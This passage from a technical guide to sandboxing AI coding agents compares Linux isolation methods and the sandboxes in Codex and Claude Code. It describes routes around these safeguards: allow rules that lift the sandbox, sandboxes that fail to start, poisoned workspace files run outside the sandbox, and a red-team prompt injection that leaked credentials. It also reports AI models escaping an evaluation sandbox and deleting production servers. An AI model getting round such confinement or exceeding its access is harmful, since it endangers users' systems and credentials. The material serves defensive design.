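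In the new tree, `/home/dev` contains only `shop`. If the test file tries to open the SSH key, the kernel returns "No such file or directory". The result is the same if the test starts another program or makes the system call directly. Bubblewrap has no policy of its own, though, so the protection depends on the options. Replacing the list above with `--bind / /` would give the tests access to the whole disk.

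Landlock leaves the directory tree as it is and adds a check when a program uses a file. A process lists the rights to restrict, such as reading or writing files, and the directories where each right is still allowed. Once the process applies these rules, the kernel refuses the listed operations everywhere else. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any. The open-source sandbox nono uses Landlock on Linux, and Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that its limits last for the life of the process.

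Landlock doesn't need a user namespace, so it works on machines that restrict user namespaces. But it covers fewer operations than a mount namespace that leaves a file out. The Linux kernel documentation has long listed changing a file's permission bits among the things Landlock can't restrict. With either method, a file that was already open stays usable, so the launcher has to close any files the command shouldn't have.

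### Network access

A new network namespace has its own interfaces, routes and firewall. At first it contains only a loopback interface, which programs inside can use to connect to each other. A connection to an outside server fails for every program because there is no route to it.

Most projects need some network access, for example to download packages. A sandbox can provide it through a proxy that runs outside the namespace and checks each requested host against a list. Programs usually learn about the proxy from environment variables, which they can ignore. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of Coder, describes a scale that grades sandboxes from 0 to 4. Such variables score 1, "cooperative enforcement", while namespaces, Landlock and seccomp score 3 because the kernel enforces them and the process can't undo them. Combining a proxy with a namespace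 works well because, if the namespace has no other way out, a program that ignores the proxy has no connection.

OpenAI uses this kind of list for its employees' Codex sessions. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

If the proxy checks only the host name against a list of allowed hosts, it can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading a secret to someone's account on the same host. GitLab adds that every service on the list extends what the agent can reach, because an agent that takes over one of those services can use that service's connections.

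The proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes in which the proxy adds API keys to requests for specific hosts, so commands in the sandbox never receive the keys. This prevents an attacker from copying a key, but the agent can still use it for any request the proxy passes on. Even if a proxy had supplied Grigorev's Amazon credentials this way, his agent could still have deleted his production servers.

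A network namespace also doesn't block sockets that appear as files, such as Docker's. The sandbox has to leave those files out of the directory tree or forbid connections to them.

### System calls

Seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs on each of its later system calls. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter, and nothing can remove it.

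When a program opens a file, the argument that identifies the file is the memory address of its path, and a seccomp filter can't read what is stored there. Seccomp can therefore block opening files altogether, but it can't block the SSH key while allowing the project's source code. It is better suited to blocking calls that coding work rarely needs, such as those for mounting filesystems, tracing other processes or creating namespaces. Blocking a call also keeps an attacker from reaching some kernel code and any bugs in it.

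The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers. A product description that mentions seccomp, the kernel's system call filter, but not what limits file access and network connections omits the more important part.

### Processes and resources

The developer's editor and browser run outside the sandbox under the same user ID as the agent. If a sandboxed program could take control of one of them, it could get around the restrictions on its own files and connections. A PID namespace prevents this by giving the sandbox its own process numbering. Programs inside the namespace can't address those outside, so they can't trace or signal them. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, so no background program can outlast the command.

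A program can still fill the memory or start new processes until the machine stops responding. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit the total memory, processor time and number of processes for a program and its descendants. Limiting disk space requires a separate quota or a fixed-size filesystem, and a supervisor outside the sandbox must enforce any time limit. These limits also protect against mistakes, since an agent can easily write a test that never finishes.

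### A sandbox built from two namespaces and Landlock

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, train a language model to carry out file tasks by writing shell commands. Each command has to run somewhere safe, and they built a compact sandbox for this that requires neither Docker nor an administrator. It runs a command in six steps:

1. A filter searches the text for patterns of recursive deletion and of fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves. It rejects any command that matches.
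2. The launcher creates a new user namespace and a new network namespace. It connects the command's input to `/dev/null` so that no program waits for someone to type.
3. Inside the namespaces, the process sets no_new_privs.
4. It asks the kernel which version of Landlock is available and applies its rules.
5. It changes to the task's working directory and starts `/bin/bash -lc` with the command.
6. A supervisor outside collects the output and kills the whole session if time runs out, which in the experiments happened after 10 seconds.

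An ordinary user can create the network namespace only with the capabilities from the new user namespace. An unprivileged process must set no_new_privs before it can restrict itself with Landlock. Bash starts last, so the limits already apply when it reads its startup files.

Su and Wen specify what the sandbox should guarantee for a process P and all its descendants:

```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ P_ro
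net(P)    = ∅
wall(P)   ≤ T_wall
```

The sandboxed process may write only in its working directory. It may read that directory and a fixed set of system directories. It has no outside network access, and it may run only for a set time. This policy gives strong protection against a test that tries to steal an SSH key, because the test could neither read the key nor send it out.

The paper doesn't prove these guarantees, and some hold better than others under the arbitrary-code test. The network namespace blocks outside connections from any program, although Su and Wen don't mention socket files. Landlock also enforces the limit on reading files for any program.

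The list of rights printed in the paper doesn't include truncating files, which Landlock has treated as a separate right since Linux 6.2. If the code matches that list, a program might still be able to empty a file outside W, despite the limit on writing.

The time limit is weaker because a program can start a new session, and the supervisor's signal to the old session might then miss it. A process namespace would solve this, but the launcher creates only user and network namespaces.

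The text filter is a small command gate, and a script can get past it. Landlock confines any deletion to W, so a deletion that the filter misses does little damage. The filter seems to be the only protection against fork bombs, because Su and Wen describe no limit on the number of processes.

These gaps probably don't matter much for training, because the model works on small tasks in temporary directories and no attacker supplies the text it reads. A developer who copied the design for an agent that reads web pages and installs packages would need to close them.

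### The Codex sandbox on Linux

Codex has to work in a developer's real project, with the developer's own compilers and libraries. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the default rules for a Git repository:

- Commands may write in the workspace, except in protected directories such as `.git` and `.codex`.
- Commands may read almost anything the user may read.
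- Commands have no network access.

On Linux, bubblewrap enforces the file rules by mounting directories in layers, each covering part of the one before:

```
/                        read-only
/home/dev/shop           writable
/home/dev/shop/.git      read-only
/home/dev/shop/.codex    read-only
```

If a protected directory doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts `/dev/null` in its place so that a command can't create it. The command also runs in its own process namespace. Before the command starts, a helper sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter that blocks network calls.

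Earlier versions of Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Landlock remains as a fallback, but it can't easily express the layers described above. If a Landlock rule grants a right for a directory, that right applies to everything beneath it, and no other rule in the same set can revoke it for a subdirectory such as `.git`. This is probably one reason Codex switched to bubblewrap.

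The two protected directories contain files that affect what happens outside the sandbox. Git can run scripts called hooks when the developer commits or switches branches. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it with full permissions. The `.codex` directory can hold Codex's own settings, including its permissions. Protecting these directories means that `git commit` needs extra permission, because it has to write in `.git`.

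OpenAI allows broad reads because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine, and it acknowledges that files with API keys may be readable too. The SSH key is therefore readable by default, and only the lack of a network connection stops the test file from sending it. If a user later gives a command network access, that command can read the key and upload it. A command can also print the key, and the harness then sends the output to the model provider as part of the conversation. According to OpenAI, a user can make specific paths unreadable while still allowing writes in the workspace. Doing this for `~/.ssh` and any cloud credentials seems worth the few minutes it takes.

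The limits on writing greatly reduce the damage from `rm -r "$OUT"/*` when `OUT` is unset. The command works through the root directory but fails on everything outside the workspace, because those files are on a read-only mount. It deletes the project's source files but not `.git`, so the developer can restore whatever Git had recorded and loses only the work since the last commit.

In the sandbox, `sort -o names.txt names.txt` still overwrites `names.txt`, because the file is in the workspace, where the sandbox allows writes. When `npm test` runs, tests that download something fail, and tests that start a local web server may fail too.

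### When the sandbox doesn't start

Bubblewrap normally needs user namespaces, which some distributions restrict. OpenAI recommends installing the distribution's own bubblewrap package. It also gives a command that turns off Ubuntu's restriction, but the command does so for every program on the machine, so the package is better where it works.

Codex displays a warning if it can't find bubblewrap or create the namespace, but a warning is easy to miss in an automated job. GitLab's agent platform restricts network and file access with Anthropic's sandbox program, which needs permission to create user and mount namespaces. If a job lacks that permission, the agent by default runs without the sandbox, and the only record is a line in the log. Since version 19.6, a GitLab setting can make such jobs fail instead. But the setting depends on finding an executable named `srt`, and a project with its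 own container image can supply any program under that name.

A short test is more reliable than the settings page. The developer can ask the agent to create a file outside the workspace and to connect to a host that isn't on the list, and both attempts should fail.

### How much kernel to share

Programs in the Codex sandbox use the same kernel as every other program on the machine. If a kernel bug lets a program take over the kernel, the program can bypass all the sandbox's limits. Containers have the same weakness, because their processes are ordinary ones that the kernel restricts with namespaces, control groups, capabilities and usually seccomp. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites recent kernel bugs that let ordinary users become root as a reason not to rely on containers alone.

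gVisor puts another program in between. As Docker explains, a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own implementation of Linux's files, memory and networking. When it needs the host's kernel, for instance to read from a disk, it makes a call from a small, filtered set. An attacker then usually has to find a bug in the Sentry first.

A microVM is a virtual machine that has few features, starts quickly and runs its own Linux kernel on virtual hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls the virtual machine, but to reach the host it still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

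| Arrangement | What handles a program's system calls | What an attacker's code must break to take over the host |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap or Landlock | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program | Usually the Sentry, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel | Usually the separate kernel, then the hypervisor |

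Start-up time is no longer a strong argument against microVMs. Pillar Security gives figures of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and about 150 for E2B's microVMs. The main difficulty is setting up the environment. OpenAI decided against containers and virtual machines for Codex because a developer's laptop often has a personal mix of tools that is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and some work depends on programs that run only on the host.

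Docker reached the opposite conclusion for agents. TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* quotes Docker's president, Mark Cavage, who argues that containers are designed on the assumption that nobody changes them after the build, while an agent immediately tries to install packages and start databases. In a microVM, the agent can do all of this as root without affecting the host's own software.

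Current products differ on whether to share the host's kernel or use microVMs. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. nono relies on Landlock and shares the host's kernel. OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp and, according to NVIDIA, blocks network access to every destination the user hasn't declared. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs.

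Products also differ in where the agent runs. Docker puts the whole agent in the microVM, and *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes how a proxy on the host supplies the agent's credentials. Willison keeps the agent on the host and sends only its commands to a separate Linux system. He argues that this stops the agent from modifying itself and makes the boundary easier to audit. However, the harness is then outside the boundary, so any tool it runs directly on the host needs its own limits.

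Moving a container into a microVM adds a stronger boundary but can also undo the container's own restrictions. Fedora Magazine warns that its microVM setup ignores the user account named in the container image and starts as root, so developers have to switch from root to another user in a startup script.

Whether the extra separation is worthwhile depends on what the agent might run. Bubblewrap is enough to contain a mistaken `rm`, which won't exploit a kernel bug. An attacker's code might exploit one, and capable models can also look for ways out on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The TechRadar column attributes the incident to a badly configured sandbox, particularly the lack of network controls and separated privileges. Its author runs a company that sells development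 environments, but the point is reasonable, because a separate kernel does little good if the network rules let the agent reach systems it can attack.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 comparison in which TNG tried six kinds of attack against nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two sandboxes of its own. None blocked every attack, though TNG judged each of them better than no sandbox. Six kinds of attack are too few to rank the products, and TNG had an interest in the result.

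### Harm through permitted files

A sandboxed command can cause harm outside the sandbox without escaping it. OpenAI gives an example involving Prettier, a program that formats code. JavaScript projects often keep their own copy in `node_modules`, a workspace directory that sandboxed commands can change. Git usually ignores `node_modules`, so the change might not appear in `git status`. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever it saves a file, the next save runs the modified copy outside the sandbox, with access to the network and the developer's keys.

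The sandbox allowed every step the agent took. It restricted only the agent's processes, and the editor, which ran outside it, trusted a file that the agent could write. Making `.git` read-only closes a similar route through Git hooks, but a project contains many other files that programs outside the sandbox may load or run, including build scripts, editor settings and compiled programs. A microVM has the same problem if the developer's editor opens a folder that the microVM can write to.

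OpenAI addresses this by combining the sandbox with training that makes the model less likely to misuse its access. The training helps more when the model decides whether to make the change than when the change comes from a malicious package whose code the model never reads. The developer can also make `node_modules` read-only except during installation, use a copy of Prettier from outside the workspace, or run the editor's tools in the sandbox. These measures protect Prettier and other installed packages, but not the project's own build scripts, which the agent may have to edit and the developer may later run outside the sandbox.

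## How command rules, capabilities and a sandbox work together

A harness can apply all three limits to the same command. The gate checks the text before anything runs, and the kernel enforces the capability sets and the sandbox while the command runs. The table below shows the result for the five sample commands, under these assumptions:

- The gate has the same rules as before, which allow `git status`, `grep`, `head`, `sort` and `npm test`.
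- The agent runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and with no_new_privs set.
- The sandbox is Codex's default for a Git repository, with writing only in the workspace, a read-only `.git` and no network.
- The gate's verdict doesn't change the sandbox. (In Codex itself, an allow rule turns the sandbox off.)

| Sample command | Command gate | No capabilities | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `git status`, then `grep` piped into `head` | Allows it, because each program has a rule | No effect, because reading the user's files needs no capability | No effect, because the command only needs to read |
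| 2. `sort -o names.txt names.txt` | Allows it, because the rule for `sort` ignores options | No effect, because the user owns the file | No effect, because the file is in the workspace |
| 3. `npm test` | Allows it, because the rule covers these two words and not the test code | Stops the tests from becoming root | Stops network connections and writes outside the workspace |
| 4. `rm -r "$OUT"/*` | Asks, because of the variable, the wildcard and the missing rule | No effect, because users may delete their own files | Stops deletions outside the workspace and in `.git` |
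| 5. `sudo mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt` | Asks, because no rule covers `sudo` or `mount` | Blocks it, because `sudo` can't become root | Blocks it, because the sandbox also sets no_new_privs |

Command 1 runs as it would without any limits. `git status` may try to save refreshed file information in `.git`, but it still prints its result if it can't write there.

The gate also allows command 2, and `sort` overwrites `names.txt`, which is what the developer wants. If the agent had named `~/.zshrc` as the output file, the gate would have allowed that too, and only the sandbox would have prevented the overwrite.

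For command 3, nearly all the protection comes from the sandbox, chiefly from the lack of a network connection.

The gate and the sandbox protect different files from command 4. If a person approves the deletion by mistake, the sandbox still protects everything outside the workspace, but the prompt was the only protection for the source files inside it. A stricter sandbox could protect those too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a setting in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, that lets the agent write files in a folder but not delete them. This setting would stop `rm`, but a program could still empty a file by overwriting it.

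Command 5 fails even if the gate allows it, so a developer who needs the disk has to mount it outside the sandbox and then, if necessary, give the agent access to `/mnt`.

### What only the command gate can do

Suppose a developer wants the agent to commit its work and push it to GitHub. The sandbox then has to let commands write in `.git` and connect to GitHub with the developer's credentials. It now permits these two commands equally:

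- `git push` normally adds new commits to the branch on the server.
- `git push --force` can replace the branch's history and remove commits that colleagues have made.

To the kernel, `git push` and `git push --force` are the same program connecting to the same host. They differ in the word `--force`, which the gate can check before the program starts. Similarly, `git commit` and a `git reset` that discards the last three commits both write locally in `.git`, so a sandbox that permits the commit also permits the reset.

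Codex's `untrusted` approval policy requires approval for destructive Git operations. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode has default rules against force-pushing over history and pushing directly to the main branch, with an exception for the branch the session is working on. According to Anthropic, the judge also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. The command's text alone is not enough to judge the risk, because a `git reset` that is harmless in a clean repository can discard a day's work in one with uncommitted changes.

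A network proxy can sometimes do part of this job. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Git traffic passes through a proxy that can check whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch. This proxy is another gate, but it checks Git requests instead of shell text. It doesn't help with a local reset, because a local reset doesn't use the network.

The gate can also prompt a person for approval before a command runs. Anthropic's sandbox proxy can prompt the user about an unfamiliar host, but that prompt covers only the connection, not what the command will do with it. Only a person can settle some questions of intent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes). A force-push might be a reasonable reading of that request, or it might horrify the user.

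Asking the user doesn't help if the user has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told the agent to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge that checks whether the user requested an action would not catch this, because the user did request it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections protect against such an attack.

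### Which layer comes first

By default, Codex starts every command inside the sandbox and asks for approval only when a command needs more access, such as to the network or a file outside the workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person.

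With this order, however, harmful actions inside the boundary may get no review. In Li's tests, Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands classed as safe 27 of 28 commands that alter or delete project files or Git data. The sandbox still protected the Git data but, as designed, let the commands change ordinary project files. Codex might therefore run command 4 without the prompt that the gate in the table would trigger.

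When Claude Code runs without its sandbox, any command covered by an allow rule or the built-in read-only list runs immediately with all the user's permissions. Claude Code asks for approval before running other commands. Auto mode applies the same rules first but sends most of the remaining actions to the judge instead of a person. The judge can catch a bad deletion inside the workspace, which Codex's default might miss. But if an ordinary allow rule covers `npm test`, the tests run unconfined.

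With its sandbox on, Claude Code can approve a command automatically because the sandbox will contain it. Anthropic says the user sees a prompt if a command tries to reach something outside the sandbox. In normal use, this works much like Codex's default.

This kind of automatic approval depends on the sandbox working on that particular run. The GitLab agent described earlier could continue without a sandbox when the job lacked the right permissions. If a harness skips approval prompts because the sandbox is enabled in the settings, but the sandbox has failed to start, nothing protects the machine. The harness should confirm for each command that the sandbox is running. If it isn't, the harness should go back to asking for approval, or stop if no one is there to give it.

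Commands that need to leave the sandbox still require approval, and both companies now offer a model that can make that decision. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, considers only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

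An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about which design is better, because attacks on Claude models without the extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The tests also gave the agents tools for controlling a web browser, so the results may not apply to shell commands.

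A product can also offer no way out of the sandbox. In Claude Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic chose this design partly because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. It later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable when the machine failed to start, but the code the agent runs stays inside. Willison's external sandboxes also run every command inside the boundary, so an approved command is still subject to the limits on files and hosts.

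### When an allow rule lifts the sandbox

OpenAI defines `allow` in Codex as permission to run a command "outside the sandbox without prompting", so a single rule can both approve a command and remove its limits. If the gate in the table worked like Codex's, its allow rules would let the first three commands run outside the sandbox. The code that `npm test` runs could then read the SSH key and send it to a server.

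A developer can create such a rule without meaning to give up the sandbox. Suppose `npm test` fails because one test downloads a file. Codex asks to run the command outside the sandbox, and the developer agrees and adds it to the allow list so that Codex won't ask again. Codex saves the rule in the developer's user configuration, not the project's, so it also applies to the next repository the developer clones, whoever wrote its tests.

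Li measured the effect in Codex 0.171.0. In this test, the user had chosen the read-only sandbox and written allow rules for ordinary inspection programs. Each test command did something that a read-only policy forbids.

| Type of test command | Lasting file changes inside the read-only sandbox | Allowed to run without it once the rules matched |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful options of allowed programs | 0 of 55 | 39 of 55 |
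| Changes to project files or Git data | 0 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Examples from published advisories | 0 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. For the sandbox, Li counted only lasting changes to files, but in 8 of the 39 allowed commands the forbidden effect was starting another program. Li also derived the 39 from the gate's verdicts instead of running every command in a live session. However, Li confirmed the mechanism in ten live runs, using five commands with each of two models. In all ten, Codex didn't start the sandbox and the command had the forbidden effect.

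**The case for OpenAI's design** is that some useful commands can't work in the sandbox. For example, one of OpenAI's own rules lets engineers view pull requests on GitHub, which requires a network connection and the user's credentials. Exempting one narrow command exposes less than giving every command in the sandbox that access. OpenAI also argues that rules are often a better fit than broadly expanding access.

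People may also turn off a sandbox that has no convenient exceptions. Codex at first had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Trębacz and colleagues worry that frustrated users will choose full access.

**The case for keeping approval and confinement independent** starts from the different mistakes that the two layers make. Let G be the set of harmful commands that the gate wrongly allows, and S the set that the sandbox fails to contain:

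```
layers independent:            harm from commands in both G and S
allow rule lifts the sandbox:  harm from every command in G
```

In Li's first group, G contains 39 commands. No command in that group made a lasting file change inside the sandbox, so with independent layers the gate's 39 mistakes would have left the files unchanged. If an allow rule lifts the sandbox, each of those mistakes takes effect. (Li chose the commands to test this weakness, so 39 of 55 is not a rate to expect in ordinary work.)

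Li therefore proposes that approving a command should never relax the sandbox. ShellPlan follows this principle, but keeping both the command rules and the sandbox is harder in practice. When Li connected ShellPlan to Codex, ShellPlan's commands ran outside Codex's sandbox, under a separate account with few privileges.

Claude Code has a similar weakness, because a program outside its sandbox controls whether the limits apply to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that program to run a command without the limits.

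The argument for independence seems stronger for programs like `sort`, which work inside the sandbox. A user who allows `sort` probably just wants to stop being asked about it, and has no reason to give it access to the whole disk. OpenAI's argument is better for viewing pull requests, since that command needs something the sandbox blocks. A rule language could suit both cases by offering separate permissions to run without asking and to run outside the sandbox.

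OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Li publicly. It says in its documentation that the purpose of these rules is to let commands run outside the sandbox, so it may not consider the behaviour a defect. But someone who starts Codex in read-only mode could reasonably expect `sort` not to write files.

Until this changes, a Codex user can avoid most of the problem by not writing allow rules for commands that already work in the sandbox. Codex runs those commands without asking under its default settings, so an allow rule removes protection without saving any prompts. If a command needs one extra directory or host, the user can give the sandbox access to it. Every command in the sandbox then gets that access, but the other limits stay in place.

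### How often people approve

All these arrangements leave some decisions to a person, at least as a fallback. Anthropic reports in two engineering posts from 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Its August 2026 figure was 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful person would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests it received. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that people engage with some questions, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, while a routine test command gives them little to disagree with.

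Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, is better evidence because the right answer was always to reject. Testers did worse as a session went on, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even near the start they rejected the dangerous command only about 17% of the time. Many people may not recognize a dangerous command, or may not expect one.

People also remove the permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules cover a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but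 they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. If attention falls with the number of prompts, as it did in the experiment, developers will probably read the remaining ones more carefully. Those prompts are also more likely to matter, because each involves a command that needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether people judge the remaining prompts better.

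Most of the remaining prompts would still be harmless. In OpenAI's sample, a person would have answered 720 questions, and Auto-review classified only 7 as deserving refusal. If those 7 were dangerous and people rejected them at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, people would stop about one. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different products and people. But even a much more attentive person would miss several.

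Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. According to Anthropic, they approve actions automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This can catch an agent that gradually goes wrong over an hour, but it doesn't help when a single command deletes a database in a second.

Prompts are therefore most useful when they are rare and concern an action that the sandbox can't distinguish from a harmless one, such as a force-push or Grigorev's Terraform operation. They should also show what will be lost, for instance the names of the servers or the number of commits. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.
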